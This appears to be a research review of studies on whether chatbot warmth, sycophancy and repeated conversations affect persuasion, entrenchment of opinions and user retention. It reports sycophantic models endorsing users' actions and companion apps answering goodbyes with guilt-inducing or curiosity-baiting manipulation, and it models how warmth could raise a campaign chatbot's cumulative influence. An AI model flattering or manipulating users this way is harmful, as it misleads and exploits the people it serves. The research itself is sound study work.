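Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the errors may come from the training conversations and not from the tone. To separate the two, they trained three small models on a larger set of 15,870 conversations, using ChatGPT's original replies and, separately, warm versions of them. The cold control had not isolated the effect of the conversations, because it changed the style too. On a test of common misconceptions, accuracy fell by 9, 9 and 3 points after training on the original replies, and by 9, 6 and 2 points after training on the warm ones. The results on general knowledge were mixed,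 with warm training doing more damage in two of the three models. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between chatty training conversations and factual tests.

This is a strong objection to blaming warmth for errors in small models. It is weaker for larger ones, because Shi and colleagues tested only models with about eight billion parameters. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on three much bigger models and found little damage. Training those models to be direct and concise might have improved their accuracy enough to hide some damage, but it would have had to do so in all three. The next step is to train the larger models on unchanged replies.

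The dispute is harder to settle for sycophancy. On Shi and colleagues' test, the three models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93 per cent of the time before any fine-tuning, so training them to be warm could hardly raise the rate. In a separate test, adding emotional sentences to questions made the models slightly less sycophantic. That doesn't fit easily with the larger error gap that Ibrahim and colleagues found when users were sad.

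### Persuading, entrenching and retaining

People often use "influence" for three different outcomes. Suppose someone rates their support for gun control at 70 out of 100 and then talks to a chatbot. If the chatbot argues against gun control and the rating falls to 60, it has persuaded them. If the chatbot agrees with them and the rating rises to 80, it has entrenched their view. If the rating stays at 70 but they come back the next day, the chatbot has retained them as a user. An agreeable model could be very good at entrenching and retaining people but unable to persuade them.

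Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people's judgments of their own behaviour. They showed that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model over eight turns.

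People who received endorsement rated themselves as more in the right. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined disputes and 1.03 points in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points respectively. Yet they considered the replies better, trusted the model more, and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again.

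One of these experiments, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, independently of its verdict. Style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends or to return to the model. These outcomes depended instead on whether the model took their side. This tests warmth more directly than the fine-tuning studies do, because the same verdict came in both styles, although each participant read only one reply.

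Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison group, so the difference between their endorsing and critical models could reflect entrenchment by the first, persuasion by the second, or both. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, included a control group that chatted about cats and dogs. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants and covered gun control, abortion, immigration and health care. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that a chatbot told to validate people's views made those views 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased certainty by 4.04 points. A chatbot told to challenge people's views made them 2.28 points less extreme. Both entrenchment and persuasion therefore occurred, and they were similar in size.

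The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of validation and facts. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeable one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable one. When neither chatbot supplied facts, there was no detectable difference. Validation did make the conversation more enjoyable. With about 240 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of validation on attitudes. Still, the results resemble those of persuasion experiments, in which facts changed people's minds and a pleasant manner made them want to talk again.

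There is some evidence that a warm tone can make people accept what a chatbot tells them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people using a chatbot to look up information agreed with its wrong answers more often when it was warm. Warmth also seemed to increase agreement with correct answers, but not significantly, and it did not affect how much people checked or how accurate they were overall. Accepting a wrong answer to a factual question is very different from changing one's mind about immigration. People looking something up usually have no position to defend, so warmth may help most with people who are already easier to persuade.

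### Opinions that shifted without instructions to persuade

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found that spoken conversations with a model did not shift opinions the way agreement alone would. A model that only agreed with people would push supporters and opponents of an idea further apart and leave the average about where it was. The researchers asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The model had instructions to maintain that feminism had gone too far, to maintain that it had not gone far enough, or just to discuss the subject, but none to persuade. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

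Compared with the control group, people who heard that feminism had not gone far enough moved 0.96 points towards that view, and those who heard that it had gone too far moved 0.38 points towards that one. When the model had no assigned position, people still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough", and those who had initially disagreed with that view moved more. The model agreeing with people cannot explain this, because it should have moved critics of feminism further towards "too far".

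The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o leaned towards one side and argued for it better. It introduced evidence in 98 per cent of conversations when defending feminism and 88 per cent when criticising it. It also engaged with people's own reasons far more often when defending feminism (85 per cent against 52). Good listeners do this, so its manner, as well as its evidence, may have contributed to the stronger effect. Some participants may also have given the more socially acceptable answer after discussing the subject, even with a machine.

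Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified about nine in ten of the conversations as sycophantic. People in those conversations felt better, thought the AI was closer to their own view and found it more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more or less than those of people in the other conversations. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that sycophancy affects how a conversation feels but not its effect on opinions.

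That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, and the estimate is compatible with an effect of about half a point in either direction, which is more than the whole shift when the model had no assigned position. The analysis also measured movement towards one end of the scale, so if flattery had helped the model argue both for and against feminism, the two effects would have partly cancelled out. It is also hard to see how a conversation could change someone's view while leaving it effectively unchallenged, as the definition of sycophancy required. Gemini's labels may reflect politeness more than a failure to challenge the person's view.

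A separate experiment supports the broader point. According to its abstract, as quoted on the website Human Progress, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings with advice from an AI. The AI flattered them and gave more reasons for the choice they already favoured, but on average its advice moved them away from that choice. This may be because even a lopsided list of reasons can include some that a person had not considered.

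A chatbot's manner is more clearly connected with retaining people than with entrenching their views or persuading them. Even for retention, validation and receptiveness seem to matter more than a friendly tone, which made no detectable difference to willingness to return in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. Entrenchment depends mainly on agreement and one-sided facts, but warmth could still cause it indirectly if training a model to be warm also makes it take the user's side. The only sign here that warmth makes a chatbot more persuasive is that people accepted wrong answers from a warm one.

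### Training a model to disagree kindly

A model can be warm without agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Hruschka and Appel's receptive chatbot acknowledged people's concerns and changed their views as much as the blunt one did. Therapists routinely combine warmth with disagreement. *Fatal deception*, an article about chatbots and vulnerable users, describes how a therapist validates a patient's emotions while challenging distorted beliefs. A model could likewise tell a worried parent that a child's fever after a vaccination must have been frightening, and then explain that such fevers are usually brief and are not a reason to skip the next dose.

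A reply may not need much validation to seem warm. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people found critical replies the least warm, but warmth did not keep rising as replies became more flattering. The exception was advice about conflicts in relationships, where the most extreme flattery seemed warmer again.

Ordinary training data contain few examples of warm disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, and that the human raters who help train models may reward kindness over correctness. They propose training models on conversations in which someone, such as a skilled therapist, disagrees warmly but honestly, and rewarding them for being both warm and accurate.

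Shi and colleagues built a set of 4,803 training examples that matched the tone to the task, with warm replies to people in distress and firm ones to people seeking agreement. They compared this with training on warm replies to everything. One test measured whether a model contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure, which is close to what a persuader must avoid. The uniformly warm models scored 27, 22 and 55 per cent for honesty on this test, while those trained on varied tones scored 42, 51 and 62. But varying the tone barely reduced sycophancy. Llama did best, resisting agreement with users 9.6 per cent of the time, up from 3.7.

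Being warm and firm in the same reply is also different from switching between the two. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closer to combining them by rewriting users' messages to be disagreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies. They aimed to stop users from talking warmth-trained models into producing harmful material, so a model trained this way might stay calm but still concede the argument. A persuader's training data would need replies that hold to the disputed claim after the user has objected several times.

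The disagreement also has to be explicit. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version of their chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. Speakers similarly mistake respectful listening for partial agreement.

Rewarding accuracy would help a model keep its position on vaccines but not on questions of value, such as the future of the monarchy. For those questions, training would have to reward consistency, but a model that is only consistent will also ignore good objections. To avoid that, developers would need pairs of conversations in which the user gives a sound reason to reconsider in one and merely sounds hurt in the other, and would reward the model for changing its position only in the first.

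## Conversations repeated over weeks

Nearly all the experiments so far gave each person one conversation with a stranger or an unfamiliar chatbot. If rapport takes weeks to build, these experiments would have missed most of its effect. Many people now talk to the same AI assistant every day. Only a few studies have followed people through repeated conversations, and the one best suited to test whether a friendlier model persuades more people has not yet reported that result.

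### A month with a friendlier or colder model

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of the language model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned about half to discuss personal subjects such as health and relationships, and the others to discuss UK policy. They also randomly varied how relationship-seeking the model was, meaning how much it showed personality, simulated emotion, disclosed things about "itself" and signaled interest in a continuing bond.

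The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's replies in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on almost 16,000 pairs of replies, each pair containing a relationship-seeking reply and a formal one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the formal reply more likely. Multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave them five versions of the model, from cold to intensely friendly, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. If someone mentioned a job interview, the coldest version might list ways to prepare, while the friendliest might say it was excited and remembered being nervous itself.

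Steering also keeps a model's style more stable than written instructions do. When simulated users asked for a different style, models following a written instruction shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Over the month, people who talked to the two friendlier versions scored an average of 10.3 points higher out of 100 on perceived understanding than people who talked to the two colder ones. They were also slightly more comfortable disclosing personal information (2.5 points) and relied on the model slightly more (2.7 points). Reliance means wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions and using its information or advice. The friendlier versions seemed more engaging and likeable but no more helpful.

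Reliance is the closest of these measures to influence, and it depended more on the subject of the conversations than on the model's personality. People who discussed personal subjects relied on the model 8.6 points more than people who discussed policy. This may only be because they had more chances to act on the model's responses, since someone can try advice about sleep the same evening but can do little with an argument about taxation.

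Engagement and attachment peaked at the moderate friendliness setting of 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because displays of emotion and claims of personal experience seem excessive from a machine. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28. A campaign that made an ordinary chatbot friendlier would therefore gain a little before the effect reversed.

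The appeal of friendliness also faded. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the friendly versions and grew to like the cold ones. Perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. The researchers' estimates imply that the gap in perceived understanding narrowed less, from about 11.5 points in the first week to about 9 in the fourth.

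Attachment, however, grew. People became sadder each week that their conversations were over, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access to the model. *Tailored to you* (2026), another study of repeated sessions, found that people felt closer to a chatbot and considered it more competent as the sessions went on, whichever version they had. Both results can be right, because people can grow attached to a chatbot while feeling less well understood by it. A friendly model's advantage should shrink over a month if persuasion depends on feeling understood, but grow if it depends on attachment.

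People may bond even with a model that isn't especially friendly. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions chatted once a week with a generic chatbot. From the third week, their views of it began to converge with their views of their own companions. People who don't already use AI companions might respond differently.

### Policy attitudes measured but not reported

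In each political conversation, the model argued for a policy, and Kirk and colleagues asked participants before and after how much they supported it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each week the model also discussed a moral dilemma with participants and talked to them about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The paper gives no results for any of these measurements, which are needed to find out whether a relationship-seeking model persuades more. The researchers have reserved them for a separate paper, which does not seem to have appeared.

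The unpublished data could be very informative. About 400 people discussed policy with one of the friendlier versions and about 400 with one of the colder ones, or roughly 8,000 conversations per group over 20 sessions. But the steering changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's sycophancy score rose from 37 to 89 per cent between the most extreme settings the researchers tested, −1.5 and 1.5. The experiment used a narrower range, but the friendlier versions may still have defended their side less firmly. If they turn out to be no more persuasive than the colder ones, their readiness to agree may have cancelled out a benefit from warmth. Participants also chose their subjects from a list of 25, so the design is poorly suited to showing whether arguments about one policy add up over time.

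The published result closest to persuasion is a change in beliefs about AI. After a month, people who had talked to the friendlier versions gave ratings 4.9 points higher on whether AI is really conscious and has feelings. In a separate experiment, 1,506 people had a single session, and a month later the friendlier versions had made no detectable difference (0.9 points). Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change requires repeated conversations.

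That is plausible, but timing is another possible explanation. People in the month-long experiment answered on the day of their last conversation, while those in the single-session experiment answered after a month without conversations. A single conversation might have shifted beliefs by several points for a day or two. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two experiments.

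The result also doesn't show that warmth made a claim more convincing. The conversations were about personal problems or policy, but a model that simulates emotion keeps implying that it has some. Someone who has heard twenty times that the model is happy to see them has been greeted warmly, but has also been told repeatedly that it has feelings. To separate the effect of warmth from the effect of these claims, researchers could compare this model with one that is equally kind but tells users plainly that it feels nothing.

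### Four weekly debates in Italy

The Talk2AI project did publish what happened to people's opinions. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes 770 Italian adults who each debated one subject with one language model in four weekly sessions. The subject was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics, and the model came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral. Participants began each session by stating their view in at least 50 words. The model had instructions to point out any fallacies, and the website suggested replies that participants could use to challenge the model, such as asking whether it was sure.

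After each session, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their views, and how human the model seemed. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to charity.

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), from the same project, sorts these ratings into five bands and follows people from one session to the next. Participants who were highly convinced of their initial arguments after the first session rarely dropped to a low band later. Their ratings of how much their opinions had changed and how human the model seemed moved more, though usually only to a neighbouring band. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that repeated conversations affect people's impressions of the model and their sense of being influenced more readily than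 their convictions.

The stable convictions are weak evidence that the models failed to persuade, because participants gave their first rating only after the first debate. If someone would have rated their arguments at 90 beforehand but rated them at 75 after all four debates, the ratings would show no change, even though the first debate had a lasting effect.

The study also had no control group. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model and a subject, but everyone debated with a model. The models had no assigned side, so even a real effect could have pushed different people in different directions.

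Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four sessions and 770 (29 per cent) also passed the quality checks. Anyone who found the debates irritating could leave, so those who remained were probably more patient with AI than average.

The claim in the paper's title, that models persuade only susceptible people, rests on correlations. People who trusted language models more beforehand reported more opinion change and found the model more human. Trust may make people easier to persuade, or more willing to say that an AI influenced them. Some people also give high ratings to most things, which could produce the same correlations. The researchers did not vary how warm the models were, so the correlation with trust does not show how a friendlier manner would affect persuasion.

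### Ten more minutes with an AI companion

A bond might also give a chatbot more power over someone who is trying to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), researchers said goodbye 1,000 times to five popular companion apps. In 37 per cent of cases the app replied with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss.

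The researchers then tested whether a longer acquaintance makes such replies more effective. They had 1,160 Americans chat with an AI companion for 5 or 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave half a neutral farewell and told the others that it wanted to say one more thing before they went. This hint kept people chatting longer, but it worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes.

The estimate is fairly precise. In an earlier experiment, people stayed for 98 seconds after saying goodbye if they received the same message, compared with 16 seconds if they received a neutral farewell. If answers varied as much in the later experiment, the extra ten minutes probably strengthened or weakened this 82-second effect by no more than about 18 seconds.

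But the hint worked mainly through curiosity, which does not depend on caring about the companion. In the earlier experiment, the companion told some people that it existed only for them and begged them not to leave. That plea might well work better after a long acquaintance, but the researchers did not test it with conversations of different lengths. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that much longer or more intimate conversations could produce a different result. The extra ten minutes might also have tired people as much as it made them feel attached to the companion.

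Keeping someone in a conversation is different from changing their mind. In a sample of people who kept typing after a manipulative farewell, 75 per cent repeated that they wanted to leave. Many still replied politely. A persuader who relies on politeness to keep people talking may gain time to argue but lose goodwill.

### An assistant that is repeatedly wrong

Repeated conversations also let people learn whether an assistant deserves their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. Participants answered 30 questions with known answers, many about physics or probability, and then received AI advice on five of them.

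The experiment that best separates the possible causes gave 420 students either a short conversation about each question or a hint that only named an answer. The advice on the first four questions was either always right or always wrong. The researchers told half of the students the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, which the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students switched to it.

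| Advice and feedback | Earlier advice always right | Earlier advice always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much less willing to follow an assistant that had misled them. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce its influence. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more often than the one that had always been right, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

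Political arguments rarely come with a correct answer that people can check, so a campaign's chatbot that misstates the cost of a policy every week may lose little trust unless somebody corrects it. The comparison with physics puzzles is limited, because people seldom have a personal stake in a puzzle, and a voter may hear the other side's corrections between conversations.

Trust also started high. In a later experiment, an AI with a perfect record persuaded people in 83 per cent of first conversations and 90 per cent of final ones, but the increase was not significant. A comparison that balanced true and false claims did suggest a gain, from 74 to 90 per cent. Overall, people seem to trust an AI considerably from the start and withdraw that trust when they see errors, so a growing relationship can add less trust.

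Comparing conversations with hints provides a further test of rapport. If talking to a reliable assistant builds a bond that makes it more persuasive, a good record should increase the influence of an assistant that converses by more than it increases the influence of one that only names an answer. The researchers found no reliable difference on their main measure. On a second measure, the change in students' confidence, a good record added 37 points to the effect of a conversation and 18 to the effect of a hint, but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). However, all five conversations took place in one sitting, and in the first experiment they averaged little more than a minute each, which is hardly enough time for a bond to form.

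Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with successful persuasion. When the AI flattered someone in its opening message, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high, after adjustment for how much the person already disagreed. This is better evidence than a rapport rating for a whole conversation, because the person could not yet have responded to the AI's argument. However, flattery was not randomly assigned, and the models may have used it in response to signs of openness that the adjustment missed. Acknowledging the person's perspective, which is closer to listening, was associated with failure, but not reliably after adjustment for the other tactics.

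The AI also abandoned its assigned position more often in later conversations. Across the experiments, it did so in 0.8 per cent of first conversations and 9 per cent of fifth ones, though some of the increase may have come from harder final questions. GPT-4.5 conceded in the earlier experiments, but GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations.

### How persuasion could add up

Even if warmth makes any one conversation little more persuasive, it could still matter by leading people to return for more conversations. A simple calculation shows how large each benefit could be.

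Suppose a chatbot argues for the same policy once a month, each session adds 10 percentage points of support, and 40 per cent of the accumulated effect remains at the next session. That share is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found a month after a single conversation. The first session produces an effect of 10 points. By the second, 4 of those points remain, and the new session brings the total to 14. By the third, 5.6 points remain, and the total rises to 15.6. With further sessions, the total approaches 10/(1 − 0.4), or 16.7 points, where each month's loss equals what the next session adds.

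If warmth makes each session 10 per cent more persuasive, each one adds 11 points and every total rises by 10 per cent. The table compares these totals with the effect of one ordinary session on someone who never returns.

| Effect at the time of each session (pp) | First | Second | Third | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persuader, person returns every month | 10 | 14 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
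| 10 per cent warmth bonus, person returns every month | 11 | 15.4 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| Ordinary persuader, person never returns | 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 |

By the third month, warmth adds 1.6 points for someone who keeps returning. Returning adds 14 points, the difference between 15.6 and 1.6.

Most people would not return every month, though. Suppose that 30 per cent of the people in each session come back for the next one, and that anyone who misses a session never returns. At the time of the third session, the average effect on everyone who started is 3.7 points, of which 1.6 come from the first session, 1.2 from the second and 0.9 from the third. The 10 per cent bonus raises the average to 4.1. If warmth instead leaves each session's effect unchanged but raises the return rate to 60 per cent, the average is 7.6.

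Doubling the return rate is a generous assumption, but raising it from 30 to about 34 per cent would have the same effect as making every session 10 per cent more persuasive. A chatbot's manner could therefore matter to a campaign even if it does not make the chatbot's arguments more persuasive.

The evidence that warmth brings people back is incomplete. People who used the receptive chatbot tested by Hruschka and Appel said they were much more willing to talk to it again, but the study didn't measure whether they did. Kirk and colleagues paid people to complete their sessions, so their high completion rate is little evidence of who would return unpaid. Their friendlier versions became less appealing over time, which suggests that any advantage in return rates might shrink after a few weeks. Even daily visits would give a companion no political influence if the person came only to talk about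 dinner and the companion never raised the policy.

The calculation also assumes that every session adds the same amount, but a chatbot may run out of new arguments, and someone who already rates a policy 95 out of 100 cannot move up by 10 points. It assumes that people who return are as easy to persuade as people who leave, although opponents may leave first. If warmth mainly keeps opponents talking, it could increase persuasion by more than the calculation suggests.

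The least realistic assumption is that 40 per cent of the remaining effect survives each month. At that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months without another session. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that about 15 per cent of the AI's effect in the comparison with canvassers and debaters remained after ten months. Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then slowly. If 15 per cent of each session's effect were permanent and the rest faded so that 40 per cent of the total remained after a month, ten monthly sessions would produce 27 points instead of 16.7, which would make bringing people back even more valuable.

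### An experiment that could settle it

To measure both benefits, researchers would have to vary warmth and argument independently over many sessions. Half the participants would talk to a warm model and half to a neutral one. Within each half, the model would argue for a policy when talking to some participants and discuss it with the others without taking a side. This repeats the design of the congestion-charge example every week or month.

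*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 Americans either to 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to a group without AI. The conversations were about personal advice, and the experiment did not separately vary whether the AI argued for a position.

The warm and neutral models would need to present the same prepared arguments in the same order, with only the surrounding wording changed. Otherwise the warm model might spend its turns on sympathy and make a weaker case. Researchers would also have to check the later transcripts for concessions, since a model that starts out friendly but agrees with everything by the fourth week would not be a fair test of warmth.

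Researchers would also have to pay participants in two ways. They would pay some for every session, so nearly all of them would complete the same number, and any advantage for the warm model would have to come from the sessions themselves. They would pay the others for the first session only and let them choose whether to return. Counting everyone who started, including those who left, would show how much bringing people back adds to the warm model's advantage.

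The last session could separate the effect of the relationship from the effect of tone. Every participant would read the same neutrally worded argument on a new subject, but half would receive it from the assistant they knew and half from an unfamiliar one. If the familiar assistant persuaded more people, the difference would have to come from their earlier conversations with it.

The experiment would need about 11,600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 1.6-point bonus in the third session, assuming the standard deviation of 25 points used earlier and a correlation of 0.8 between people's answers before and after. An experiment the size of the one by Kirk and colleagues could reliably detect a bonus only if it were at least about 3.7 points. Asking about the policy several times would reduce the noise. The most important measurement should come months later, in a survey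 with no visible link to the chatbot, so that people have no reason to try to please an assistant they have come to like.
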